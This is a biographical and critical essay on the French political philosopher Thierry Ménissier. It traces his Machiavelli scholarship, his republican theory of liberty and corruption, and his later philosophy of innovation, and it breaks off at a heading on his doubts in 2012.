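# Thierry Ménissier: from Machiavelli scholarship to the ethics of AI

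## Training in philosophy and the doctorate on Machiavelli (to 2001)

Thierry Ménissier is a French political philosopher and a professor at Université Grenoble Alpes. He became known for his studies of the Florentine writer Niccolò Machiavelli (1469–1527) and now works mainly on innovation and artificial intelligence. He teaches the philosophy of innovation in master's programmes at Grenoble, where he directed a research chair on ethics and AI from 2019 to 2024. He also supervises doctoral theses at IPhiG, the Grenoble Institute of Philosophy. One of his students, Alexandre Bretel, defended a thesis in May 2026 on what Hans Jonas, Günther Anders and Hannah Arendt can contribute to the ethics of AI.

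### From the agrégation to the doctorate

In *Esprit critique et IA*, a set of slides from June 2026, Ménissier lists his degrees, starting with the agrégation in philosophy, a competitive examination through which the French state recruits teachers. He then lists two DEAs (diplômes d'études approfondies), postgraduate diplomas that at the time prepared students for a doctorate. One was in epistemology and the history of science at Paris I Panthéon-Sorbonne. The other was in political thought at the École des hautes études en sciences sociales (EHESS), a Paris graduate school for the social sciences, where he stayed for his doctorate. After the doctorate, a French academic can become a maître de conférences, a tenured university teacher ranking below professor, and can obtain the habilitation à diriger des recherches (HDR), which qualifies a scholar to supervise theses. Ménissier's HDR is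 in political science, from the Institut d'études politiques in Grenoble.

He first read Machiavelli's *The Prince* at twenty. In *L'antimachiavélisme de Pierre Manent*, Ménissier (2014) dates his decision to write a thesis to March 1995. By then he had taught philosophy in secondary schools for five years and was translating Machiavelli for the pleasure of the language. He kept finding obscurities when he read the work philosophically, and he wanted a guide. Claude Lefort's vast and learned *Le Travail de l'œuvre* (1972) and Pierre Manent's shorter, more personal *Naissances de la politique moderne* (1977) were the dominant philosophical commentaries in French. Two of Manent's sentences persuaded him to write the thesis. In Machiavelli's world, Manent wrote, "the air is thin and the sky low over the hostile lances", and a mysterious darkening hides the intelligible sky, the realm of Ideas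 where Platonists look for standards. Ménissier describes the effect on him as suffocation. He spent the next five years on a thesis under Manent's direction.

The pairing was odd because Manent opposes Machiavelli. He argues that anyone who praises Machiavelli's "realism" has already conceded that murders and conspiracies are more real than the long stretches of political life without them. Ménissier took up the question behind this verdict, whether Machiavelli leaves politics any moral standard, without simply adopting the verdict itself.

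The thesis, *Le problème de l'histoire dans la pensée politique de Machiavel* ("The problem of history in Machiavelli's political thought"), dates from 2000. Machiavelli was a popular thesis subject in France at the time. Grafiati's *Dissertationen zum Thema „Machiavel (1469-1527)“*, an online list of dissertations, includes at least seven French theses on him from 1998 to 2001. Cristina Ion wrote on *The Prince*, also at the EHESS, and Marie Gaille on liberty and civil conflict.

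### Machiavelli, his two books and republicanism

Machiavelli was an official for fourteen years before he wrote the books that made him famous. In 1494 the army of the French king Charles VIII crossed Italy in a matter of weeks, and a popular rising in Florence drove out the Medici, the family of bankers and patrons who had discreetly controlled the city. Florence became a republic again, and four years later Machiavelli, an outsider of modest family, became secretary of its Second Chancery. He handled letters to subject towns and went on missions to the warlord Cesare Borgia, to Pope Julius II, to the Emperor Maximilian and four times to the French court. He also organised a citizen militia, which Spanish troops massacred at Prato in 1512. The Medici then returned to power. Machiavelli lost his post, was imprisoned and tortured, and afterwards withdrew to his small estate at Sant'Andrea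 in Percussina.

Machiavelli wrote both *The Prince* and the *Discourses on Livy* during this retirement. *The Prince* is a short treatise on principalities, and its problem is how a new ruler without a dynasty can take and keep power. Machiavelli sent it to Lorenzo de' Medici the younger, whose family had just ruined him. In the much longer *Discourses*, he uses the opening books of Livy's history of Rome to think about republics. They probably grew out of talks he gave to a circle of friends, many with republican sympathies, in the Rucellai family's gardens. In his introduction to *Machiavel. Ombres et lumières du politique*, Ménissier (2017) argues that Machiavelli addressed *The Prince* to adversaries, which friends had to understand when they read it, and the *Discourses* to friends, but under the eyes of the Medici. He concludes that readers should ask of every passage whom Machiavelli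 meant to reach. Neither book appeared in print before Machiavelli's death.

In political theory, republicanism is the tradition that ties freedom to shared laws and active citizenship. Florence's version was civic humanism, in which chancellors such as Coluccio Salutati and Leonardo Bruni drew on Greek and Roman authors to defend the republic. Present-day theorists disagree about where Machiavelli belongs. Ménissier (2008) describes two camps in his survey of recent scholarship, *Dix années d'actualité bibliographique de Machiavel (1997-2007)*. Liberals, including Manent and the American Harvey Mansfield, put individual liberty first. Republicans, among whom he places the historians J. G. A. Pocock and Quentin Skinner, hold that human beings realise their nature as citizens. Ménissier's own early reading fits neither camp very well, because its main actors are groups rather than individuals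 and its citizens never reach the concord that classical republicans hoped for.

### The argument of 1998

*La rupture machiavélienne dans la découverte du jeu social des passions* (Ménissier, 1998), a paper for a conference in Rouen, begins with the Italian wars. From 1494 until Machiavelli's death in 1527, French, Spanish, Swiss and German forces plundered the peninsula. These events broke down the inherited ways of thinking about history and politics, and Machiavelli had to replace them. He developed a new political morality and a new way of relating the moderns to the ancients. Ménissier calls him an author "forced into innovation by the rupture of the times", but does little in the paper to prove this causal claim. He gives it some support in the 2017 introduction, where he notes that Francesco Guicciardini and Donato Giannotti, who lived through the same wars, also gave republican thought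 a realist turn.

For Ménissier, the richest part of Machiavelli's innovation concerns the passions. Machiavelli gives them a basic role in every normal community, whereas classical philosophers had considered them unfit for a healthy political life because they lead to irrational and selfish acts. Nobody can calm them permanently, and those that philosophers call good never finally defeat those they call bad. In any political body, whatever its constitution, the passions act on one another, and this interplay, which goes on beneath the level of institutions, forms the fabric of society. This is why Ménissier calls Machiavelli a kind of precursor of political sociology and insists that he was not yet thinking about the modern State.

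In a principality, the interplay is between one man and his people. Chapters 16 to 19 of *The Prince* take up a stock theme, the virtues of a ruler, and reverse the usual answers. A prince should seem generous without ruining himself. Men obey a ruler they think cruel more readily than a merciful one. A frank ruler gives up half his weapons, and fear often works better than love. The appearance of virtue protects the prince, and Ménissier explains this by what everyone in the state wants and feels. The desire to acquire is natural in prince and subject alike, but nature has made human beings able to desire everything and unable to obtain it all, so discontent is permanent. People also follow leaders they fear, and they rather enjoy illusions. The prince's superiority lies in self-knowledge. He knows that he desires, what he desires, and that such desire is ordinary. On this account, *virtù*,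 Machiavelli's word for the quality that lets a ruler master events, is only the brute force of desire made conscious.

Ménissier's example is Cesare Borgia, who got the better of the petty lords of the Romagna and his own ambitious lieutenants because, unlike them, he put preserving his authority ahead of immediate enjoyment. The example fits the definition a little awkwardly, since Borgia stands out for his restraint. The two are consistent only if knowing one's desire already gives some control over it, which Ménissier assumes without argument. He concludes that power in a principality works less by domination than by fascination, and compares it with that of the populist leaders of the preceding fifty years. On this account, Machiavellianism is a confusion of orders, in which feeling intrudes on government, rather than unbridled power.

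Republics are even more agitated. Machiavelli borrows the word "humours" (*umori*) from the medicine of his time to describe the opposed desires of the nobles, who want to command, and the people, who do not want to be commanded. A prince channels these desires with his masks, whereas a republic lets each group express its own. This leads to open conflicts, which Machiavelli calls tumults (*tumulti*). In the *Discourses* he argues that the tumults between nobles and plebs were the first cause of Rome's liberty. He sees the wish for consensus as itself the disease, unlike the Aristotelians who dominated fifteenth-century political thought and expected passing disagreements to end in harmony. In his view, a pacified republic is a republic in name only and soon proves unable to defend itself against an invader.

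Laws and institutions (*ordini*) complete the scheme. Good ones let the humours find expression and channel the resulting conflicts instead of repressing them, much as a form brings out the qualities of a material. Rome managed this and Florence did not, as Machiavelli explains in his *Florentine Histories*, so the same kind of quarrel strengthened one city and weakened the other. Politics must then sort good tumults from bad, but Ménissier gives no test for doing so in advance, and the comparison between the two cities sorts them only by their results. Giovanni Giuseppe Balestrieri went further in a 2017 Strasbourg thesis, whose abstract Grafiati reproduces, arguing that Machiavelli contradicts himself so often about social conflict that no theory of freedom can rest on it. The contrast between Rome and Florence may be one of those contradictions, or the three terms may explain it, if institutions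 do make the difference. Ménissier takes the second view.

The historian Michel Senellart had found some precedents for *The Prince* in the rediscovery of anger as a political force and of Aristotle's "physics of power". Ménissier accepts them in part, but replies that none of these earlier writers told a ruler to use the passions to make up for an illegitimate seizure of power. He finds no precedent at all for Machiavelli's treatment of the passions of republics, and so he speaks of a rupture. Because this argument relies on the absence of precedents, a single good one would weaken it. Skinner also explains Machiavelli by his context, but comes closer to seeing continuity. In the preface that Dagorn (2002) quotes in *Machiavel en actes*, Skinner presents Machiavelli as an heir of the humanists who attacked humanist values, sometimes satirically, while still fundamentally subscribing to them.

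Ménissier praises the republics but does not think Machiavelli's theory of liberty redeems his advice to princes, for three reasons. First, corrupt Florence cannot renew itself and must wait for a single wise lawgiver, which brings back the logic of principalities. Second, republics that are always close to breaking apart turn to wars of conquest, for which the virtuous citizen must be ready to die. Third, Machiavelli wants to revive the pagan religions, including their bloody sacrifices, because their terror would rouse a people whom Christianity has made passive. Ménissier is willing to attribute the need for a lawgiver to Florence's circumstances. But he thinks the wars and the sacrifices make republican liberty depend on sacrificing the individual, so nobody can save Machiavelli from Machiavellianism. Manent would agree with much of this but rejects the lesson, whereas Ménissier suggests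 that politics may be Machiavellian by nature and that the difficulty lies in accepting this.

### A worked example: Machiavelli and Montaigne

The new relation to the ancients gets only a few lines in the Rouen paper. *Autorité des Anciens et autorité politique chez Machiavel et Montaigne* (Ménissier, 2005) develops it by comparing Machiavelli with Michel de Montaigne, the French essayist and mayor of Bordeaux who lived through his country's wars of religion. Both men came after a generation or more of humanists who had put the classics to direct use. Bruni, for instance, modelled a funeral speech of 1428 on the one Thucydides gives Pericles, to defend Florentine ideals against the duke of Milan. Ménissier calls Machiavelli and Montaigne "bad pupils of humanism". Both tested the ancients without being hostile to them. Machiavelli warned that forgetting the past and loving antiquity immoderately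 both harm one's understanding of the present. Montaigne spoke of transplanting the ancients' thoughts into his own soil, which Ménissier interprets as a test of which ones would grow there.

Machiavelli's use of Cicero is the most extreme example of the method. In *De Officiis*, Cicero compares human conduct with that of animals and advises against imitating them. Machiavelli takes up the comparison in chapter 18 of *The Prince* but reverses the advice, arguing that a ruler must know how to use the beast as well as the man, with the cunning of the fox and the force of the lion.

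Despite this apparent break with tradition, both writers return to the ancients by another route. Both thought the Greeks and Romans had themselves tested human nature under pressure, so reading them means repeating the test with them. Machiavelli fully understands Borgia's conduct as a new prince only by comparing him with Cyrus, Romulus, Moses and Theseus. Montaigne likewise compares the magnanimity of François de Guise at the siege of Rouen with the clemency of the emperor Augustus. The position is more qualified than that of 1998. Machiavelli still breaks with his teachers, but a certain reading of Livy makes the break possible.

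The comparison then moves from the authority of books to the authority of rulers. Aristotle based political authority on a natural hierarchy and described the household in the same terms, with the husband ruling his wife as an aristocracy rules and parents ruling their children as kings. Modern theorists, from Hobbes on, based it instead on a contract between calculating individuals. Machiavelli and Montaigne wrote after the first foundation had failed and before anyone had built the second. Montaigne held that laws keep their authority because they are laws, not because they are just, and he saw no other foundation for them. Machiavelli based authority on the passions. His Borgia governs by love and fear while avoiding contempt and hatred. In a republic, where concord is out of reach, leaders must create a community of feeling around the defence of the homeland. The 1998 paper had explained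 more about why the groups in a free city quarrel than about why they stay together, and Ménissier's answer to the second question is their passionate attachment to the homeland.

The article closes with the far larger hypothesis that modern Europe may have begun by adopting an anticlassical stance under the cover of classicism. Ménissier supports this with broad histories of culture, such as Rémi Brague's account of Europeans as latecomers who, like the Romans, transmit what they did not invent. Two writers are little evidence for a thesis about a civilisation, and Ménissier himself says that the attitude is less distinct in other authors of the century. The case is much stronger for Machiavelli alone, since chapter 18 of *The Prince* makes sense only to a reader who sees that it both draws on Cicero and reverses him.

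### The book of 2001

The doctorate led to a book, *Machiavel, la politique et l'histoire. Enjeux philosophiques*, published by Presses universitaires de France (PUF) in 2001. According to Ménissier's 2008 survey, the book compares Machiavelli with his chosen models, the political historians of antiquity, and so brings out the "universal history" that he draws from his genealogy of civic virtue. This is a general view of history that emerges from Machiavelli's answers to the question of where civic virtue came from. In the Rouen paper, Ménissier had already given a reason to treat history in Machiavelli as a philosophical problem. Machiavelli combined years of political experience with constant reading of the ancients, and Ménissier saw in this a permanent exchange between contingent events and the universal questions of the classical tradition.

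The book was one of several publications in quick succession. Hatier had published Ménissier's translation of *The Prince* in 1999, and in 2001 PUF also published a collective commentary on *The Prince* that he edited with the philosopher Yves Charles Zarka. By then he had some standing in the field. *Machiavel* (2002), a notice by the editor of the journal EspacesTemps.net on the April 2001 issue of the *Magazine Littéraire*, named him among the French specialists who had written for that issue. In May 2002, Dagorn, writing for the same journal, listed Ménissier's own book among recent publications under an inexact title, *L'historiographie politique de Machiavel*, without assessing it, then turned to Skinner.

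## Republicanism in Machiavelli and in present-day France (from 2002)

By 2008 Ménissier was a maître de conférences in political philosophy at Université Pierre-Mendès-France (Grenoble 2), which later merged into Université Grenoble Alpes. In the author's note to his survey of that year, he lists this post, the agrégation and the doctorate, but no HDR. By June 2014 he was a professor and had co-supervised Roudier's *Machiavel, une biographie* (2014), a thesis on Machiavelli's early letters. He therefore probably obtained the HDR between 2008 and June 2014.

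Ménissier also continued to work on Machiavelli's language. His *Vocabulaire de Machiavel* (2002) analyses the basic terms, and his translation of *The Prince* had a second edition in 2007. He strongly criticises older French translations. Yves Lévy's, which students long relied on, translates *principato* as "monarchy", which Ménissier thinks falsifies the whole treatise. A 1798 translation of the *Discourses* almost always renders *mutazioni* (changes) as "revolutions".

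### Law, order and freedom

In 2006 Ménissier and Marie Gaille-Nikodimov edited the collection *Lectures de Machiavel*. His own chapter, *République, ordre collectif et liberté civile* (Ménissier, 2006), begins with the republic that Machiavelli served. Its Great Council, created in December 1494, brought together three thousand citizens, who voted on laws and taxes and chose the officials. Under the Medici, a few hundred rich men had made the decisions. The council gave the small and middle bourgeoisie a share in them, although no more than one adult man in four or five took part. The great families wanted a narrower government, and the quarrel nearly paralysed the city between 1499 and 1502. In 1502 it appointed Piero Soderini head of the executive for life. Machiavelli therefore knew from experience that the republic was weak, and he wanted to know whether ordinary citizens could govern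 in dangerous times.

In Ménissier's reconstruction, law, collective order and civil freedom depend on one another. Freedom belongs first to the city, which is free when it makes its own fundamental law, and individuals are free as members of such a city. The laws protect this freedom only while citizens care enough to apply them and also to change them, because fortune upsets every fixed arrangement. A perfect republic is one that can modify itself. Roman law even provided for emergencies through the dictatorship, a temporary grant of exceptional powers. A republic without such a provision must either keep its laws and collapse or break them to survive, and then people get used to breaking them.

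Citizens learn to care about the public good partly by holding office. Machiavelli observes that men who criticise the government from the square change their minds once they sit in the palace and see the whole situation. This requires a limited, civic equality that leaves differences of wealth and rank in place. Ménissier's example is the revolt of the Ciompi, the wool workers of Florence. Machiavelli gives their leader a powerful speech on the natural equality of men, yet he presents the revolt as weakening the city, which recovers when the middle classes return to power.

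Machiavelli traces Rome's examples of virtue to good education, good education to good laws, and good laws to the tumults that most writers condemn. When the Roman people wanted a law, they demonstrated, closed the shops or refused to enlist, and the Senate had to satisfy them because it needed soldiers. By Machiavelli's count, these quarrels led to the exile of no more than eight or ten citizens in more than three hundred years. He would also make the people the guardians of liberty, arguing that it is safer with those who least want to seize it and that the people have no wish to command.

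The 1998 paper left open how to tell a good tumult from a bad one. Machiavelli never states a test, so Ménissier derives one. A conflict is good if it maintains the tension between the groups and gives their passions a political outlet, without either side winning permanently. In Rome the people gained a share in offices and armies, acquired some of the nobles' qualities and did not make laws solely for their own advantage. In Florence the popular party crushed the nobles and made laws for its own benefit, and the city lost the nobles' courage in war. A conflict also turns bad when one side puts its hopes in a strongman. This test is better than judging by the final result, since an observer can see during a quarrel whether the winners are shutting out the losers, but it is less helpful to anyone who wants to stop them. Ménissier acknowledges that Machiavelli never designed a constitution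 to fit his theory, though Machiavelli admired the French Parlement, a court the king had placed as a third party between the nobles and the people.

### A heterodox republican

Several historians had already placed Machiavelli in a long republican tradition. Hans Baron traced it to the Florentine chancellors, and Pocock and Skinner extended it to the English and American revolutions. Skinner then distinguished two currents within it. In the Aristotelian one, human beings fulfil their nature by taking part in politics. In the Roman one, to which he assigns Machiavelli, people have many different aims and take part in politics to protect their freedom to pursue them. This makes Skinner less of an Aristotelian than Ménissier's 2008 sketch of the two camps suggests. Ménissier values this work because it lets republicans criticise the individualism of liberal democracies with a fairly simple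 set of concepts. But he thinks even the Roman version makes Machiavelli too orthodox.

His main objection is that Machiavelli's view of human nature differs from Aristotle's. For Aristotle, the city is a community that aims at a good and self-sufficient life, and agreement is natural to it. Machiavelli's human beings are permanently discontented and have no natural sociability on which a city could rest. In *La corruption du peuple* (Ménissier, 2021), he calls Machiavelli's republicanism "heterodox" because Machiavelli considers some disorders fruitful, whereas republicans usually seek consensus. In the 2006 chapter he also criticises how Pocock and Skinner treat war. Skinner stresses the defence of the homeland, but Machiavelli's Rome attacked its neighbours and turned its allies into subjects. Machiavelli held that a state cannot live quietly within small borders, because if it has no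 enemy abroad it will find one at home.

Ménissier finds a better model in Lefort's idea of "wild democracy". Lefort developed it in the 1970s as an alternative to Marxism, which he criticised for its dream of a united society and for producing a bureaucracy. In his view, every society is divided from the start. Unlike tyrannies, which deny this division, democracies accept it and use the risk of breaking apart to keep reinventing liberty. Like a wildcat strike, such a democracy is "wild" because it arises without permission from any established authority.

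The second half of the chapter fits this model less well, because it gives leaders a large part. Machiavelli says that a crowd without a leader is useless. On Ménissier's reading, the crowd becomes a people only when someone, usually from its own ranks, draws it into common action. Consuls such as Scipio and Manlius Torquatus did this by rousing the Romans' passions in defence of the city. A leader therefore gets his authority from the people's willingness to follow him. Such a leader may seize power, and Machiavelli warns of this with the case of Cosimo de' Medici, who took control of Florence in 1434. If a corrupt republic needs one man to reform it, something must make him hand power back, and Machiavelli can only appeal to the man's better nature. Ménissier suggests that this may be the fundamental impasse of Machiavelli's thought. Ménissier had already raised this problem of the single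 lawgiver in 1998, and he still has no solution to it.

The title of Ménissier's next book on Machiavelli, *Machiavel ou la politique du centaure* (2010), recalls chapter 18 of *The Prince*. There Machiavelli advises princes to use both law, which he associates with man, and force, which he associates with beasts. He supports this advice with the ancient story that Achilles was raised by the centaur Chiron. The centaur also suits the republic described in the 2006 chapter, where laws hold only because unruly passions sustain them.

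### The debate with Manent

Manent, Ménissier's former supervisor, objects to the word "realism" and also sees in Machiavelli a "defeat of the universal". He argues that Machiavelli strips individuals of the capacities that classical philosophy granted them and treats events as if no general idea could make sense of them. In his view, cruelty looks salutary and violence indispensable only to a reader who has accepted these premises. In *Les Métamorphoses de la cité* (2010), Manent adds that Machiavelli set modern societies in motion without a goal.

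Replying to Manent in 2014, Ménissier first separates him from Leo Strauss, the political philosopher who called Machiavelli an apostle of evil. Manent is less indignant than Strauss and more interested in what modernity means. Ménissier answers that Machiavelli was not fully modern, because he broke with the classics but never imagined history as guided by reason towards a bright future, as Manent grants in his later books. Ménissier also argues that Manent and Machiavelli face the same problem. Machiavelli asked how power takes effect because Florence, at the mercy of its great families and foreign armies, no longer had a definite political form. Manent asks what form Europe can have now that the nation-state is in crisis.

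Ménissier even finds Manent agreeing with Machiavelli. Manent believes that Europe owes its fertility to its division into rival nations, which reminds Ménissier of the humours whose opposition kept Rome free. The comparison is loose, because Rome's nobles and plebs quarrelled inside one city and their quarrels did good by producing laws that bound both, whereas rival nations have no such common law. Ménissier concedes much of the charge of endless movement. He accepts some link between Machiavelli and the speed of modern life, and he worries that economic and technological innovation now carries even the best-established institutions along with it. He leaves the moral objection largely unanswered. He makes a fair case that Manent needs Machiavelli in order to think about politics, but Manent could need Machiavelli's questions and still reject his view of good and evil.

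### A liberty for contemporaries

Around 2009 Ménissier began to present a political theory of his own. In September 2009 he gave *A quelles conditions une théorie politique peut-elle être normative ?* (2009), on when a theory may say how politics ought to be, at a political science congress in Grenoble. That month he also published *« Recomposer » l'intérêt général* (2009), which he presented as a response to the crisis of classical republicanism. He followed these with a book, *La Liberté des contemporains* (Ménissier, 2011), subtitled "why the Republic must be renovated". Its central part begins with a chapter on escaping the dilemma of the "two liberties".

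The dilemma goes back to a lecture that the liberal writer Benjamin Constant gave in Paris in 1819. Constant said that citizens of the ancient republics exercised sovereignty together. They deliberated in public on war and peace, voted on laws and judged magistrates, and in return accepted the community's authority over their private lives. Modern citizens, he argued, live in large commercial states where a single vote counts for little, so they want security in their private pursuits and leave government to representatives. Constant preferred modern liberty but warned that people absorbed in private life might give up their share of political power too easily. In the twentieth century Isaiah Berlin drew a related contrast between "positive" liberty, which Ménissier takes to mean participation in civic life, and "negative" liberty, the absence of obstacles.

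Ménissier thinks that today's citizens cannot choose either the liberty of the ancients or the liberty of the moderns. Guérard de Latour (2012) explains in *Envisaging the Future of Republicanism in France* that Ménissier calls this opposition a dialectic in Kant's sense, because each position leads back to the other, and the way out is to stop choosing between them. The liberty of the ancients no longer fits because liberalism has made individual interest, private property and respect for a private sphere part of how people understand themselves, and no republic can ask them to give these up. The liberty of the moderns is also insufficient, because individuals gain liberty, and some influence over their future, through a civic community. Ménissier still believes, with Rousseau, that citizens can rise above their private interests.

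His main proposal is to "recompose" the general interest. Unelected juries and deliberative assemblies would express social interests, while elected representatives would express the public interest. The general interest would emerge from a continuing exchange between them, in which neither simply gave way to the other. Ménissier looks for signs of this capacity for collective judgement outside politics too, for example in literary prizes that consult ordinary readers as well as experts. He also wants to reconcile private property with social solidarity. The review *Chronique « Philosophie morale et politique »* (2013) praised the book for confronting republican ideas with the decline of state sovereignty.

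Guérard de Latour admires the aim but finds the position unclear. Ménissier hardly discusses neo-republicans such as Philip Pettit, who defines liberty as the absence of domination. He considers them too liberal because they do not treat the people or the nation as a possible source of civic community. Yet his idea of a recomposed general interest is very close to Pettit's model, in which citizens contest public decisions to correct the faults of representation. She also asks whether Ménissier values participation for itself, as Aristotle does, or as a way to protect private liberties. The first answer is hard to reconcile with respect for different ways of life, and the second would make him a neo-republican.

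Her last objection is the most damaging. Ménissier claims Machiavelli as his model, but he also promotes fraternity and *philia*, Aristotle's civic friendship. In a 2006 chapter, he had written that Machiavelli conceives equality without relying on any such bond. In 2021 he suggests that *philia*, which allows a kind of parity between people of unequal status, can serve as a pattern for Machiavelli's idea of equality, though he admits that Machiavelli never claimed this ancestry. That makes *philia* compatible with Machiavelli's unequal society, but it does not explain how friendship and permanent conflict can both hold a city together.

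### The corruption of the people

Ménissier kept writing about republics after he turned to the philosophy of innovation. Corruption was already his main subject of research in 2008. Cairn.info's *Thierry Ménissier* page lists a 2015 article on corrupt republics and civic virtue, and his book *Philosophie de la corruption* followed in 2018. In a 2021 article, he distinguishes two meanings of corruption. Under the influence of liberalism, people now usually understand it as a breach of legal rules. For republicans, it depends on how far citizens commit themselves to the public good. In this second sense, a republic could be thoroughly corrupt even if everyone in it behaved correctly.

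Private virtues can even do harm. Machiavelli blamed Soderini's patience and humanity for leaving Florence defenceless. He judged the people just as strictly. The Gracchi, two tribunes of noble birth, proposed laws to give the Roman people a share of the public land. Ménissier considers the people's claim legitimate, but Machiavelli thought Rome's decline began with these laws because they ended the frugality that kept the city strong. Although Machiavelli takes the people's side, he concludes that a republic must restrain their desires.

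Ménissier identifies several signs of corruption. Citizens lose their attachment to the city, put their private business first, or no longer want the same law to apply to themselves as to others. The city stops punishing people who have served it well, and they come to believe that they may do anything. The disappearance of tumults is another sign. Ménissier places Machiavelli among Constant's "ancients" on the question of attachment to the city. He adds that a purely legal and technocratic state may weaken the affection that holds citizens together.

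Ménissier opens the article with the protests of the Gilets jaunes ("yellow vests") in France and the crowd's entry into the US Capitol in January 2021, and asks what Machiavelli can teach about them. He does not return to either case. By his criteria, popular anger at elected representatives does not prove corruption, and indifference would be a worse sign. The entry into the Capitol looks more like the bad conflict described in the 2006 chapter, in which one party stakes everything on a single man. For Ménissier, a people does not exist in advance. A group becomes one by managing to act together and to last, so neither crowd can speak as "the people" simply by claiming the name.

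## The turn to the philosophy of innovation (2010 to 2021)

Ménissier was speaking publicly about innovation by 4 November 2010, less than a year before *La Liberté des contemporains* came out, so he took up the subject while he was still completing his theory of the republic. The philosopher Roger-Pol Droit, in "Ne confondons plus innovations et progrès !", his review of Ménissier's 2021 book on innovation, also wrote that Ménissier had worked on the subject for about ten years.

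In the 2010 talk, *Création et innovation, l'expérience philosophique* (Ménissier, 2010), he asked whether new philosophical concepts are creations, like works of art, or innovations, like tools that meet a need. The social contract looks like a tool, since he traces it to writers who wanted to restrain royal power after the St Bartholomew's Day massacre of 1572. But Hannah Arendt had pointed out that works of art outlast the needs of their makers, and Ménissier thinks good concepts do too. He concluded that philosophy resembles both creation and innovation. Technology hardly interested him yet, but he was already treating political ideas as he had treated Machiavelli's in 1998, as inventions that people are forced to make in a crisis.

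He made innovation itself the subject in *Philosophie et innovation, ou philosophie de l'innovation ?* (Ménissier, 2011), an article for the philosophy journal *Klesis*. With a few exceptions, such as Bernard Stiegler, philosophers had fallen behind economists, sociologists, management scholars and historians on the subject. Ménissier suggests this is because academic philosophers tend to dislike technology and are reluctant to borrow management concepts that reflect the competitive outlook of business. They can also appeal to Hegel's remark that the owl of Minerva flies only at dusk, meaning that philosophy understands an age when it is ending. Ménissier grants that such delay can be prudent, but he doesn't accept that it excuses philosophers from studying changes that begin outside their field. His own motive was partly political. New technologies were changing how citizens behave, and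 he thought that anyone who wants to say how a republic should be organised must take them into account.

Ménissier defines an innovation as an invention that changes what producers or users do. The steam engine and the home computer qualify because they reorganised industry and society. Inventions often happen by accident, whereas people look for innovations because they feel a lack. He qualifies this by noting that nobody in early industrial Europe could have described all the needs that the steam engine would meet. Real innovations change people's needs, as the internet did within about ten years. Some have nothing to do with machines or markets, and he counts progressive taxation and social security among the great social innovations of the nineteenth century.

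### Progress and innovation

In the article, Ménissier suggests that innovation may be replacing progress as the way people understand change. He uses "progress" to mean the modern belief that knowledge accumulates along a fairly straight line, that people control their techniques, and that human life improves as a result. This belief went into open crisis in 1914, when the most developed nations went to war with one another. Yet Ménissier quotes the physicist Étienne Klein, who observes that we claim to have stopped believing in progress but cling to it because we dread that it might stop.

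Ménissier identifies two differences between progress and innovation. The first is that progress was a general hope for humanity, whereas innovation consists of specific technical, scientific or social changes, which people often consider in relation to a market. These changes have no common direction, and he borrows the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk's description of them as a chaos of regional developments out of step with one another. The second difference is that believers in progress assumed discoverers kept control of what they had made, whereas innovators lose it, both because discoveries are often unexpected and because universities, companies and the surrounding economy all take part in spreading them.

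The point about control is hard to reconcile with his own examples. The steam engine belongs to the great age of progress, and by his account it too went far beyond what its contemporaries could foresee. People may have lost their confidence that they were in control, rather than control itself. The contrast between a shared hope and scattered changes is more convincing, and others have drawn a similar one. The sociologist Martuccelli (2016), in *L'innovation, le nouvel imaginaire du changement*, argues that technical innovation had only a limited place within the idea of progress and became the new picture of change after that idea fell into crisis. Godin, in *Making sense of innovation*, finds that innovation was a contested concept for more than 500 years and, from the Reformation on, mostly a pejorative one. Its good reputation is therefore recent, which supports Ménissier's view that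 innovation is more than a new label for progress.

In 2011 he was fairly hopeful about the replacement, which he thought could restore societies' relation to the future and revive part of the spirit of the Enlightenment. He was thinking more of d'Alembert's hope that inventive science and technique would serve the happiness of the greatest number than of Kant's ideal of people who give themselves their own rules. But Kant and Comte counted new techniques as progress only if they served a moral purpose, which Condorcet called "the real perfecting of man", and nobody had yet given innovation such a purpose. Much of the article is about where that purpose might come from.

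### Making and acting

Innovation also blurs two old distinctions, the first between the natural and the artificial. Ménissier thinks that computing and nanotechnology bind people so closely to their products that the human species is becoming a mystery to itself. If some people were "enhanced" by technology, it would no longer be obvious what all human beings have in common.

The other distinction, between making and acting, comes from Aristotle. Making (*poiesis*) aims at a product separate from the activity, as when a builder makes a house. Acting (*praxis*) is its own end, as in Ménissier's examples of a dancer's movements and a teacher's lecture. He reverses the two Greek terms in one sentence of the article but uses them correctly in his examples. The classical tradition ranked making below acting because the worth of making lies in its product.

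Arendt revived this ranking in the twentieth century. She distinguished labour, which keeps life going, from work, which makes lasting things, and both from action, in which people begin something new among their equals. As Ménissier reads her, modern societies valued labour and work at the expense of action, and the disasters of totalitarianism and mass consumption show why action must come first again. This view seems to leave philosophers with little good to say about technology, but Ménissier replies that Arendt was criticising how industrial societies used it, and that societies of innovation may be different. He also appeals to "natality", her word for the fact that birth keeps bringing into the world newcomers who can start afresh.

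The appeal to Arendt gives his argument limited support. In the passage he quotes, she says that natality is the root of the capacity to act, but she does not extend this to making. He also does not show that societies of innovation have left industrial production behind. He leaves a good question, how making things could be part of a free life, to a future "postindustrial philosophical anthropology".

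### Utopia and the republic

Ménissier turns to utopia for his ethics of innovation. He defines utopia as the attempt to work out the best viable world. Plato never meant to build his ideal city, but Saint-Simon, Marx and Comte wanted to realise theirs, and Ménissier thinks they partly succeeded. People now expect science to make their lives easier and technology to push back the limits of body, mind and age. Because they live inside the modern utopia, they no longer see it or take guidance from it.

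Two of its features are still missing. One is equal access to well-being, including at least medical care and a decent education for everyone. The other is balance with the environment, for example in how people manage natural resources and waste. For Ménissier, innovation is complete only when it meets both conditions. He wants philosophers to apply them and to continuously judge what "better for humans" means for each new technology, in what he calls permanent assizes of utopia. He does not explain why philosophers should have this authority. The citizen juries he proposed in *La Liberté des contemporains* the same year would be more obvious judges in a republic.

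The last part of the programme concerns the republic. Ménissier borrows *idéopraxie* from Lucien Jaume, a historian of political ideas, who uses it for theories that shape how an established society practises politics. In France the dominant one is republicanism, and Ménissier wants to renovate it. He points out that political concepts were innovations in their time, from the Greek *polis* to civil disobedience and free, secular, compulsory schooling. He therefore thinks political philosophers should look for new concepts that could strengthen today's weakened political ties.

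He suggests two places to begin, digital media and regional policy. Mobile phones, blogs and social networks let individuals record and publish what they witness, and he sees in them an emerging "fifth power" that belongs neither to political authority nor to economic domination. A democracy will benefit from it only if citizens develop civic and technical skills together. In regional policy, the French state promoted local production systems from 1998 and then "competitiveness clusters", which bring universities, public authorities and industry together locally. This policy concentrates resources, and Ménissier asks how it can serve the equality the Republic promises.

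### Doubts in 2012

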